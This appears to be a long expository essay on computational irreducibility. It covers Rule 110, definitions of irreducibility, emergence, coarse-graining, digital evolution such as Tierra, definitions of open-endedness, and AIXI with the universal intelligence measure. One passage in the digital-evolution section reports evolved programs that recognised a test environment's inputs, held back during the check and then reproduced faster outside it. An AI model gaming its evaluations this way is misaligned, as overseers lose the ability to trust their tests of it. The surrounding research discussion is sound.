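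Some questions about Rule 110 are therefore undecidable too, but they take a different form from the halting problem because the automaton never halts. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a structure labelled F will ever appear when the automaton starts from a given central pattern.

### Wolfram's conjecture and a stricter definition

Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that the only way to predict a computationally irreducible system's behaviour is by "going through as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself" (quoted in Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022, *Setting the Demons Loose*).

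For most rules, irreducibility is a conjecture. Wolfram based it on computer experiments and on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that nearly every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as powerful as a universal computer. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata, and Wolfram does not prove that the principle implies irreducibility.

The look of an automaton's pattern is a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram sorts automata by eye into four classes, and expects most members of the random-looking class 3 and the more structured class 4 to be irreducible. Rule 90's output looks random when it starts from a random row, and Tabatabaei Ghomi uses it as his example of class 3. But Rule 90 has an excellent shortcut, which can't be seen in the picture and took an argument about odd and even numbers to find. Rule 30 might also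 have a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to make Wolfram's statement exact. Taken literally, it requires every method of finding row *n* to produce all the earlier rows. They consider this too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered copy of each row and correct only the last one, which would avoid the earlier rows without saving any work. They also reject a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity, because an automaton that merely adds a black cell to each end of a solid black block would satisfy it. They think it is not enough to require that no method be faster than running the automaton, because this leaves out Wolfram's idea that a predictor must follow roughly the same path.

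Their own definition applies to programs that compute row *n* for every *n*, because for a single *n* the fastest program just prints a stored answer. An automaton is irreducible if every such program produces, in order, data from which one fixed helper program can quickly reconstruct each earlier row. "Quickly" means that, as *n* grows, the helper's running time becomes negligible compared with the best simulation's average time per row.

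Zwirn and Delahaye prove that an irreducible automaton has no shortcut. For any program that computes row *n*, the helper can write out each earlier row as soon as the data for it appear. Together, the program and helper form a step-by-step simulation that takes only negligibly longer than the program alone. If the program were much faster than the best simulation, this combined simulation would be too, which is a contradiction.

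The theorem applies only to automata that meet the definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove that any particular one does. They leave this as an open problem and list Rules 30 and 110 as candidates.

### What P-completeness shows

The best evidence about a specific rule comes from *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006). P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is in P if *t* counts towards the input size, because running the automaton takes about *t*² cell updates. Neary and Woods proved that the problem is also P-complete, meaning that a translation that takes little computation can turn any problem in P into a question about the colour of a cell in Rule 110. Cook's universality proof did not establish this, because his simulation of a Turing machine seemed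 to run exponentially slower than the machine itself. Neary and Woods found a simulation that is slower only by a polynomial factor.

P-completeness is evidence about how much parallel computers can help. With one processor for each cell, running Rule 110 for *t* steps takes *t* rounds. Rule 90 needs only about log *t* rounds, because the processors can combine the relevant starting cells in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If a reasonable number of processors could predict Rule 110 in nearly as few rounds, they could solve every problem in P about as quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, Rule 110 has no shortcut like Rule 90's that works from every starting row.

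The theorem does not show that predicting row *t* requires *t* steps. It is consistent with a method that takes *t*¹·⁵ updates instead of *t*², which would be a thousand times faster at row 1,000,000. It also does not show that any particular starting row, such as a single black cell, is hard to predict. A universal system can run easy programs as well as hard ones. For example, someone could encode the loan program in a starting row of Rule 110 and still calculate the number of months to repayment with one logarithm.

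*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell on row *N* requires simulating every step in sequence.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the time hierarchy theorem to give an unconditional proof that no general method can make an efficient universal Turing machine much faster. According to the theorem, a computer given somewhat more time can solve some problems that it could not solve before, so some programs cannot be sped up much. An efficient universal machine can imitate any other machine with little delay, so a general way of speeding it up would speed up those programs too. The argument is weaker for Rule 110 because its imitation is slow. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes on the order of *t*² log *t* steps to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine. A better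 method might avoid much of that work.

### Emergence as the need for simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau used irreducibility to explain emergence. Philosophers call a feature of a whole system emergent if it seems new and unpredictable even to someone who knows all about the parts. In 1997 Bedau proposed that a feature is weakly emergent if people can derive it only by simulation, following the interactions of the parts from beginning to end.

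Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, explains the idea by comparing a pendulum with a pinball machine. A formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but finding out where a pinball will be requires playing or simulating the game. Bedau argues that nobody can find a formula for pinball if the ball's path is computationally irreducible. This is his reply to a sceptic who might say that a future genius could find one, since people also lacked the pendulum formula before somebody invented trigonometry. On his account, emergence is a fact about the system and will not disappear as people learn more.

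Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility cannot guarantee this. He considers several possible meanings of "irreducible" and argues that each rules out only prediction that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise.

He thinks Wolfram's own meaning is closest to the halting problem, which rules out only a single algorithm that works for every case. Many algorithms might each settle a large share of the cases, as the deciders for five-state Turing machines do. A scientist who wants to predict one kind of process does not need an algorithm that works for every kind.

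Other readings concern the speed of prediction, and Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates them with three algorithms for counting bacteria. One bacterium divides in two, both divide again, and so on for *n* generations with no deaths. Algorithm A adds one for every bacterium that divides in each generation, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation. Algorithm C calculates 2ⁿ directly by repeated squaring. To reach 2²⁰, for example, it goes from 2 to 2², 2⁴, 2⁵, 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰.

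| Generations | A: additions | B: doublings | C: squarings and doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 | 14 |

A process can be predictable even if no formula leads straight to its outcome. Some writers call a process irreducible if it lacks such a formula. Both A and B go through every generation, but B would still predict A's result long before A finished, even if nobody could find algorithm C.

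Zwirn and Delahaye's definition is more demanding, but it concerns how the running time grows as *n* increases without limit. A wasteful version of B that spends 100 operations on each generation would still take time proportional to *n*, as B does, yet B would always finish first and so predict its result. Even A is faster than the wasteful version for the first nine generations and falls behind only at the tenth, when it needs 1,023 operations against 1,000. A theorem about growth rates does not rule out a faster method at any particular *n*.

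Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates include Rules 30 and 110 and the powers of two written in decimal. Algorithm C also casts doubt on the powers of two, because repeated squaring can reach a given power without computing most of the earlier ones.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns, exactly in a time that grows only as a power of the input size. But approximate solutions are often quick to find and good enough. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba found approximate solutions in a time proportional to the size of the problem.

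He then argues that no science predicts perfectly. Weather forecasters, for instance, grade predictions with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect record to 2 for being certain and wrong every time. A forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she gives each forecast a 60 per cent probability and 0.66 if she gives each 90 per cent. Predictions in every science vary in accuracy, precision, confidence and how far ahead they extend.

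Bedau therefore faces a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means not perfectly predictable, every physical system counts as emergent, and the word no longer distinguishes some systems from others. If predictions only have to meet ordinary scientific standards, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

His point about running times is correct but minor. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that any Turing machine can be sped up by any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. If such gains counted as prediction, nothing would be irreducible, so any useful definition of irreducibility has to ignore them. The points about single cases and precision are much more serious. Rule 30 illustrates both. When it starts from a single black cell, its outermost cells are always black, and when coin tosses set its starting cells, half its cells are black on average.

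In 2008 Bedau specified that he meant derivations that are accurate and complete. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this makes every physical system emergent, because nobody predicts one with complete accuracy. That is true of pinball machines and the weather, where measurements contain errors, but not of cellular automata or computer programs, which have exact states. Rule 90, for example, can be predicted exactly and completely, so Bedau's definition does not make every such system emergent. The definition would separate Rule 90 from Rule 30 if somebody proved that Rule 30 is irreducible.

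### Coarse-graining

Tabatabaei Ghomi supports his argument about precision with work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they ask whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might follow a simpler rule on a larger scale. They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and choose a way to summarise each block as a single cell. They accept the summary only if summarising the row and then running a new rule for one step gives exactly the same row as running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising.

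For example, Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three cells are black. If we look only at every third step, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This works because three black cells in a row under Rule 146 can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine three steps earlier, which make up three whole blocks.

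Rule 128 is easy to predict because every run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. If the longest run on the starting row is 100 black blocks, the last one disappears after 50 steps of Rule 128, or 150 steps of Rule 146.

This prediction is exact, but every block with at least one white cell looks the same in the summary, so the summary omits the single black cells and pairs that make the pattern look random. Two starting rows with the same summary will always have the same summary later, even though differences between their full patterns can spread without limit.

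Israeli and Goldenfeld found large-scale rules for 240 of the 256 automata. Not all of these rules are simpler than the original. The large-scale rule for Rule 90 is Rule 90 itself, and some automata have large-scale rules with dozens of colours.

Rule 110 also has a predictable but trivial summary. The rule never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can occur only on the starting row. If we call a block of five cells black only when it is 01010, every block is white after the first five steps and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a slightly more informative example. They summarised a universal fourteen-colour automaton by a four-colour automaton that never changes, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

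Israeli and Goldenfeld found no large-scale rule for sixteen automata, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. They suspect this is only because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) later introduced a much faster way to search for two-colour summaries. The search covered every possibility for blocks of up to seven cells, which would have taken the original method about 10²⁷ years. It still found no summaries for the same sixteen rules, and whether any of them has a large-scale rule remains unknown. Wolfram classifies the behaviour of one of them, rule 154, as simple, so resistance to coarse-graining is not a reliable sign of irreducibility either.

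These results show that some questions about a complicated automaton can have easy answers. But people can't freely choose which questions do, because most summaries follow no rule of their own. The results don't justify Tabatabaei Ghomi's claim that irreducibility, however defined, disappears in a coarse-grained view. Rule 30, a leading candidate for irreducibility, has no known coarse-graining, and the simple summary of Rule 110 is nearly empty.

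The philosopher Philippe Huneman makes coarse-graining part of the definition of emergence. In his view, an interesting emergent system is irreducible in its details but follows stable regularities on a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this definition still relies on irreducibility to make the details unpredictable. He is more sympathetic to treating emergence as a matter of degree, depending on how much detail one must discard before prediction becomes possible. This degree is hard to measure, however. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed using the amount of simulation that a derivation needs, but conceded that this may depend on the formal system used for the derivation.

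Wolfram accepts in his 2024 essay that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects about which people can find something out with limited effort, and he writes that science mostly works within them. He still regards irreducibility as a hard limit that neither people nor AI can overcome. On this view, a given question about an irreducible system may or may not have a quick answer.

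He also tested whether a neural network could find such pockets. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's patterns, each 64 cells wide, and had it continue new ones. Its continuations were mostly right where the behaviour was simple, but often only roughly right where the behaviour was complex. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. This is weak evidence that the complex parts have no shortcut, because he tested only one network on one automaton, and a network could miss a shortcut that exists. For example, one trained on pictures of Rule 90 could fail to discover the comparison of binary digits.

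## Artificial evolution and novelty without end

A cellular automaton applies one fixed rule forever, whereas biological evolution keeps producing organisms that do new things. Researchers in artificial life reproduce this process with programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space. These systems are the natural test of the claim that the only way to learn what an open-ended system will do is to run it.

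### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the classic example, Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. The biologist Thomas Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into it that only copies itself. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts their positions to get its length. It then reserves a free block of that length and calls a copying routine, which fills the block one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own processor and starts doing the same.

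The markers are patterns of four digits: 1111 for the beginning, 1110 for the end and 1100 for the copying routine. A program that needs the routine gives the complementary pattern, 0011, and Tierra searches memory in both directions for the nearest 1100. Programs can write only in their own blocks but can execute instructions anywhere.

Ray also built in errors and death. Tierra flips about one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that have caused many errors. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that complex ecologies appeared the first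 time Tierra ran without crashing.

Parasites appeared early in Tierra. One kind begins when a single-bit error changes the copying routine's marker from 1100 to 1110, the end marker. A program with this error calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the routine, Tierra's search may find it in a full-length neighbour, and the offspring then uses the neighbour's code to copy itself.

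Programs resistant to these parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that evaded the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved after that. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and uses it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and later gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups, and to cheats that exploited the groups.

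A careful reader of the code could have foreseen the 45-instruction parasite, though nobody designed it. The original program consists of 80 five-bit instructions, so only 400 single-bit errors are possible. Ray's figures also allow a rough forecast of when the error that produces this parasite will occur. Each new copy has between a 1 in 12,500 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing it, and each copy takes about 813 executed instructions, so the error should occur about once in every 4 to 10 million instructions. Other errors can produce parasites too, and Ray reports that the first ones typically appear within a few million instructions. The later stages are much harder to predict, because a program's success depends on which others are already in the memory.

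### Why the novelty ran out

Ray considered his programs capable of open-ended evolution. Other researchers came to think that Tierra and its successors settle into producing variations on familiar types after an early burst of novelty. The settings may be partly responsible. If every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn, short programs reproduce sooner, so selection favours brevity over new abilities.

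Selection can also suppress the changes that evolution depends on. Most mutations are harmful, and Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rates, the rates fell to zero. This helped the programs in the short run but stopped them from adapting later. In other experiments, evolved programs filled up with useless code, which made random changes less likely to hit anything important.

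Another limit is that the world may run out of challenges. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discuss POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that have to cross them. They expect it to stall once the agents can cross every terrain that its encoding can represent, a property prediction they derive from the system's design. The performance of AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month of training. Using a larger agent or more tasks widened the range of what the agent could do.

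### Two surprises

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about digital evolution. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs at high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from reproducing any faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly outside it.

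He randomised the inputs, but the rates still rose. Some programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped them up, so some of them got through the test. He solved the problem only by tracking rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The other surprise comes from work on a six-legged robot that had to keep walking after damage. The researchers ran an evolutionary search in simulation for the fastest gait at each combination of the share of the time each foot spent on the ground. The search found a gait even for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

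In both cases people had predicted that something could not happen, and running the system proved them wrong. But their mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning of the kind Turing described. Ofria could have noticed the repeated inputs, and the robot's designers could have thought of its elbows. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a difference from what the experimenter expected. They also call it a well-known result of computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. That overstates the halting theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every program. The anecdotes also can't show how often predictions fail, because the editors picked them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

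Theory does predict some things about digital evolution. In Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, higher mutation rates led to smaller genomes. Existing biological theory predicted this for the coding part of the genome. No model had predicted that the non-coding part would shrink too, but researchers later built a mathematical model that explained it. Repeated runs can also show a regularity that a single run does not. In an experiment on the Avida platform, about half the populations evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers were equal, but each did so differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions.

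### What counts as open-ended

Researchers have not agreed on what "open-ended" means. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) mention four families of definitions: continual novelty, evolution without bound, continual production of complexity, and open-endedness as a defining feature of life.

Some researchers in artificial life measure open-endedness from the record of a run. In the 1990s Bedau, whose account of emergence relies on irreducibility, and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a statistic called evolutionary activity. Each component of the system, such as each distinct program, has a counter that grows for as long as the component persists. To separate useful innovations from lucky ones, researchers compare the counters with those from a "shadow" run in which survival is random. Evolution is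 unbounded on this measure if useful innovations accumulate activity without limit. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record but not in Echo, an artificial ecology by the computer scientist John Holland. The measure does not require the innovations to be unpredictable.

The definition that Hughes and colleagues propose does require it. An observer studies the first *t* things a system produces and uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the average error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

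- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will always later meet something harder to predict. Learnability means that further study always improves the prediction of any given item. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the odds of every pixel and later noise is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to new, unrelated kinds of noise fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for an alien who already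 knows everything in them.

This definition requires open-ended systems to be somewhat unpredictable, so the claim under test is partly true before anyone examines one. But the systems only have to be unpredictable to an observer who learns from their past outputs. Someone who also has the code might predict them much better, as with Turing's number-answering program.

The definition also admits some very simple systems, such as a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step, depending on a coin toss. After *t* steps, the best forecast of any later value is the current one, and its average squared error at step *T* is *T* − *t*. This error grows with *T* and shrinks with *t*, so the counter is open-ended for an observer who measures error in this way. Yet anyone can calculate the probability of each future value without running the counter. Running a second copy would not reveal the exact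 values, because its coin tosses would differ.

### Systems driven by language models

Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because such an observer eventually has nothing left to learn. People may still find the model open-ended, since they forget. Somebody reading through Wikipedia would keep finding new things, but would eventually forget the earlier articles needed to understand the later ones.

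They concede that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when a prompt contains material from outside the dataset. They expect open-endedness to come from combining language models with a process that proposes new things, tests them and builds on the results. Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, work this way. Both use language models to rewrite programs and save promising versions for further rewriting. Both also score new versions with automatic tests, so they may stall, as POET would, once the tests have nothing more to reward.

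No experiment could show that such a system will produce novelty forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness over a limited time, which researchers can test by running the system. By that definition, AdA was open-ended for about a month.

### A theorem about undecidable adaptation

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) connects open-endedness with undecidability. It treats a system as a program that computes a state for each point in time. The system shows open-ended evolution, for a chosen measure of complexity, if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one.

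A program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order passes this test when the measure is Kolmogorov complexity. Only finitely many strings have programs shorter than any given length, so an endless list of different strings has to keep reaching higher complexities. But the list is completely predictable. Counting the empty string as entry 0, entry *n* is *n* + 1 written in binary without its first digit. A system can therefore be open-ended under this definition and still have a shortcut that gives any later output without running the system up to that point.

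*Strong* open-ended evolution also requires that complexity not fall significantly. Small drops are allowed, but they must not grow as fast as the complexity itself. The list of strings fails this condition because the last string of 20 digits comes just before a string of 21 zeros, which a very short program can print.

The theorem also needs a measure that does not rank coin tosses as the most complex strings. One such measure is sophistication, which counts only the structure in a string. A nearly shortest description of the string can be split into a program that always halts and the data it works on. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program in any such split. For a million coin tosses, the program can just print its data, so the sophistication is low. It is also low for a million alternating 0s and 1s, because the whole description is short. For a page of English, one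 might think of spelling and grammar as the program and the writer's choices as the data.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a state adapted if a short program can turn it into a description of the environment at that time. For example, the program might take an organism's genetic information and return the location of food. They prove that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute when those states occur.

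Their argument supposes that a program D could compute the *i*th adapted state from the number *i*, and that all these states differ. D and *i* then describe the state, with D as the structure and *i* as the data. This description is nearly the shortest one whenever *i* is incompressible. A much shorter description of the state would also give a short description of *i*, because one could run D on 1, 2, 3 and so on until it produced the state.

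If D is 1,000 bits long, the state's sophistication is therefore at most about 1,000 bits whenever *i* is incompressible, even if *i* has a million digits. Most numbers are incompressible or nearly so, so the sophistication keeps returning to a low level and the evolution is not strongly open-ended. The full proof allows for a small term that grows extremely slowly with *i*. It follows that no program can list even an infinite subset of the adapted times. How the system adapts is also uncomputable, in the sense that no program can produce the sequence of short programs that link the adapted states to their environments.

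### What the theorem leaves open

The system's state at any particular time is still computable, since one can run the system until then. But no program can compute when and how the system adapts. This includes programs that run the system, so the theorem does not support the idea that running succeeds where analysis fails.

The argument also restricts which systems can be strongly open-ended. A computable system's complete history is a computable sequence, so its sophistication keeps returning to a low level too. Only a sequence that leaves out some of the states could avoid this.

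The full set of adapted states does not seem able to satisfy strong open-endedness if a program can compute both the system and its environment. Only finitely many programs are short enough to count as a link between a state and its environment. A search could try all of them on every state, a few steps at a time, and report each success. It would list infinitely many adapted times, which strong open-endedness rules out. The theorem would then apply to an ordinary simulation only if one counted only some of its adapted states.

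Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' example is a version of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model in which programs evolve towards the busy beaver function. Unlike in an ordinary simulation, computing the model's next state requires solving the halting problem.

The proof covers only sophistication and two related measures, but Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for every adequate measure that gives random strings a low value. They acknowledge that an algorithm by the physicist Charles Bennett appears to contradict this conjecture, because it generates strings with great logical depth, which is the time needed to compute a string from a nearly shortest description.

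Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) give undecidability a more active role in *Biological arrow of time*. They conjecture that when organisms encode large-scale patterns in their own parts, a tension arises between what the organisms can encode and what their environment makes possible. Major transitions such as the origin of multicellular life would resolve this tension by creating new ways to encode information. This hypothesis about biology does not provide the computable example that the theorem lacks.

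### Finite machines

The theorem assumes that the system can pass through infinitely many states, which no real computer can do. A deterministic machine with *b* bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so it must eventually repeat one. Whether it will ever reach a certain state is therefore decidable, because one can run it until it repeats. But that could take too long in practice. Tierra's memory alone has 300,000 bits and about 10⁹⁰³⁰⁹ possible contents, too many for any run to go through.

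Adams and colleagues define open-endedness for finite systems. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that influences the organism, then compare the organism with isolated systems of the same size that follow one fixed rule. An isolated cellular automaton of *w* cells must repeat within 2ʷ steps. The organism is open-ended if its sequence of states or rules takes longer than that to repeat and no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states. The second condition excludes Rule 30, which may produce endless novelty on an unlimited row, because its rule never changes.

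They tested three ways of changing an organism's rule at each step. In the first, random noise flips entries in the rule. In the second, eight environment cells encode the new rule in binary. In the third, the rule reverses its outcome for each three-cell pattern that is at least as common in the organism as in the environment. For example, if 101 is the only such pattern under Rule 30, the organism changes to Rule 62. The table gives the percentage of sampled cases that were open-ended.

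| Organism's width | Random noise | Environment only | Organism and environment, equal widths | Organism and environment, environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 5 cells | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 7 cells | 0.00047 | 0.7 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that only the method that takes account of the organism's own state keeps working as systems grow. But they studied very small systems. A seven-cell organism counts as unbounded if it goes just 128 steps without repeating. If its environment also has seven cells, the two together, including the organism's changing rule, have about 4.2 million possible states, few enough for a computer to check them all.

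An organism can also meet this definition and be trivial to predict. One example is a ring of three cells, one of them black. The environment is a clock that makes the organism use Rule 204, which changes nothing, for ten steps, and then Rule 240, which moves the black cell one place to the right, for one step. The organism takes 33 steps to repeat, well over the limit of 2³ = 8. No fixed rule could produce its behaviour, because a ring that stays the same for one step under a fixed rule stays the same forever. The organism is therefore open-ended by Adams and colleagues' definition. Yet after *t* steps the black cell has moved ⌊*t*/11⌋ places, so a single division gives its position after a billion steps.

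## AIXI and the problem of defining intelligence

Definitions of intelligence vary as much as definitions of open-endedness do, and they matter for the claim that anything people can fully analyse is too simple to be intelligent.

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an obvious candidate for a counterexample to Dyson's law. The law concerns machines that people can build and run but not understand. AIXI can't be run, but its definition fits on one line and mathematicians have proved theorems about it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and named its uncomputability as its major drawback.

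### The formula

AIXI deals with an unknown environment in turns. In each turn it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to collect as much reward as possible in a lifetime of *m* turns. In turn *k* it takes the action

*a*ₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *a*ₖ is the action in turn *k*, *e*ₖ is the percept that follows it, and *r*ₖ is the reward in that percept.
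- *p* is a program for a fixed universal Turing machine, the *reference machine*. Each program represents a possible environment, which takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs percepts. The last sum covers every program that would answer the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ.
- *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight.
- Each Σₑ adds up the results for all possible percepts, and each max picks the action with the highest total. "Arg max" returns that action instead of its total.

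In every turn, AIXI first discards the programs that would have produced different percepts from those it has received. It keeps all the others, but gives a program 1,024 times as much weight as one ten bits longer. AIXI then plans backwards from the end of its life. It works out the best last action for every possible history, uses the results to find the best action for the turn before, and continues back to the present. It takes the best action for the current turn, receives a new percept and starts again. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits the rule of keeping every consistent hypothesis to Epicurus, the preference for simple ones to William of Ockham, and the planning to the mathematician Richard Bellman.

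### Why nobody can run AIXI

No computer can complete even the first step, because the halting problem rules out any general method for determining whether a program that has produced no output so far will eventually produce the right percept.

No program, even one that can keep revising its guess, always settles on a correct action for AIXI in its original form with an unlimited lifetime. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for at least some reference machines. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good. AIXI may then take either, but the tie is hard to establish. The other is that the original definition of future reward assumes that the environment never stops sending percepts. Leike and Hutter avoid both obstacles by changing that definition and accepting any nearly optimal action. A program can approximate this weaker agent, but nobody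 watching the program can know when its guesses have settled.

If AIXI's lifetime is fixed in advance, only finitely many histories are possible, and a finite table can list an action for each. Some program therefore prints the correct table, although finding that program is difficult. Similarly, for any single halting question, some one-line program gives the correct answer.

Researchers have run rough approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The theorems about AIXI did not predict how well this approximation would play, so researchers had to run it to find out.

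The theorems do establish general properties. For example, AIXI's forecasts of the reward from its own behaviour become accurate over time in any computable environment, as Leike and Hutter (2015) discuss in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Every agent with an established proof of optimality worked by modelling its environment, as AIXI does, until Kim and Lee (2026) presented one in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that predicts its future rewards directly.

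### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᴱ⁾ *V*(π, *E*)

where the sum covers every computable environment *E* whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, *E*) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K(*E*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simple environments count for more.

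Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, which intelligence tests already reward. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

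A toy version with three environments shows how the score works. The agent has two actions, up and down, and any reward in turn *k* is 2⁻ᵏ unless stated otherwise. The last two environments are adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples.

- Button: the agent gets the reward whenever it chooses up.
- Alternation: it gets the reward whenever its action differs from the previous one, so it gets nothing in the first turn.
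- Slide: the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Down means resting there, for a sixteenth of the usual reward. Up means climbing, for no reward, but in the next turn the agent slides down and gets the full reward whatever it does.

Suppose their complexities are 3, 5 and 6 bits. The table gives each agent's total reward in each environment and its weighted score.

| Agent | Button (weight 1/8) | Alternation (1/32) | Slide (1/64) | Score |
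|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.001 |
| Alternates, starting with up | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.104 |
| Always up | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.130 |
| Tries up once, then decides | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.146 |

The last agent keeps choosing up if its first action brings a reward and otherwise alternates, so anyone can predict its every move. No agent can do better in any of the three environments, so this one behaves as AIXI would if they were the only possibilities. AIXI itself gets the highest possible score over all computable environments, but neither AIXI nor the score is computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty with both. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) sought a practical test to approximate the score.

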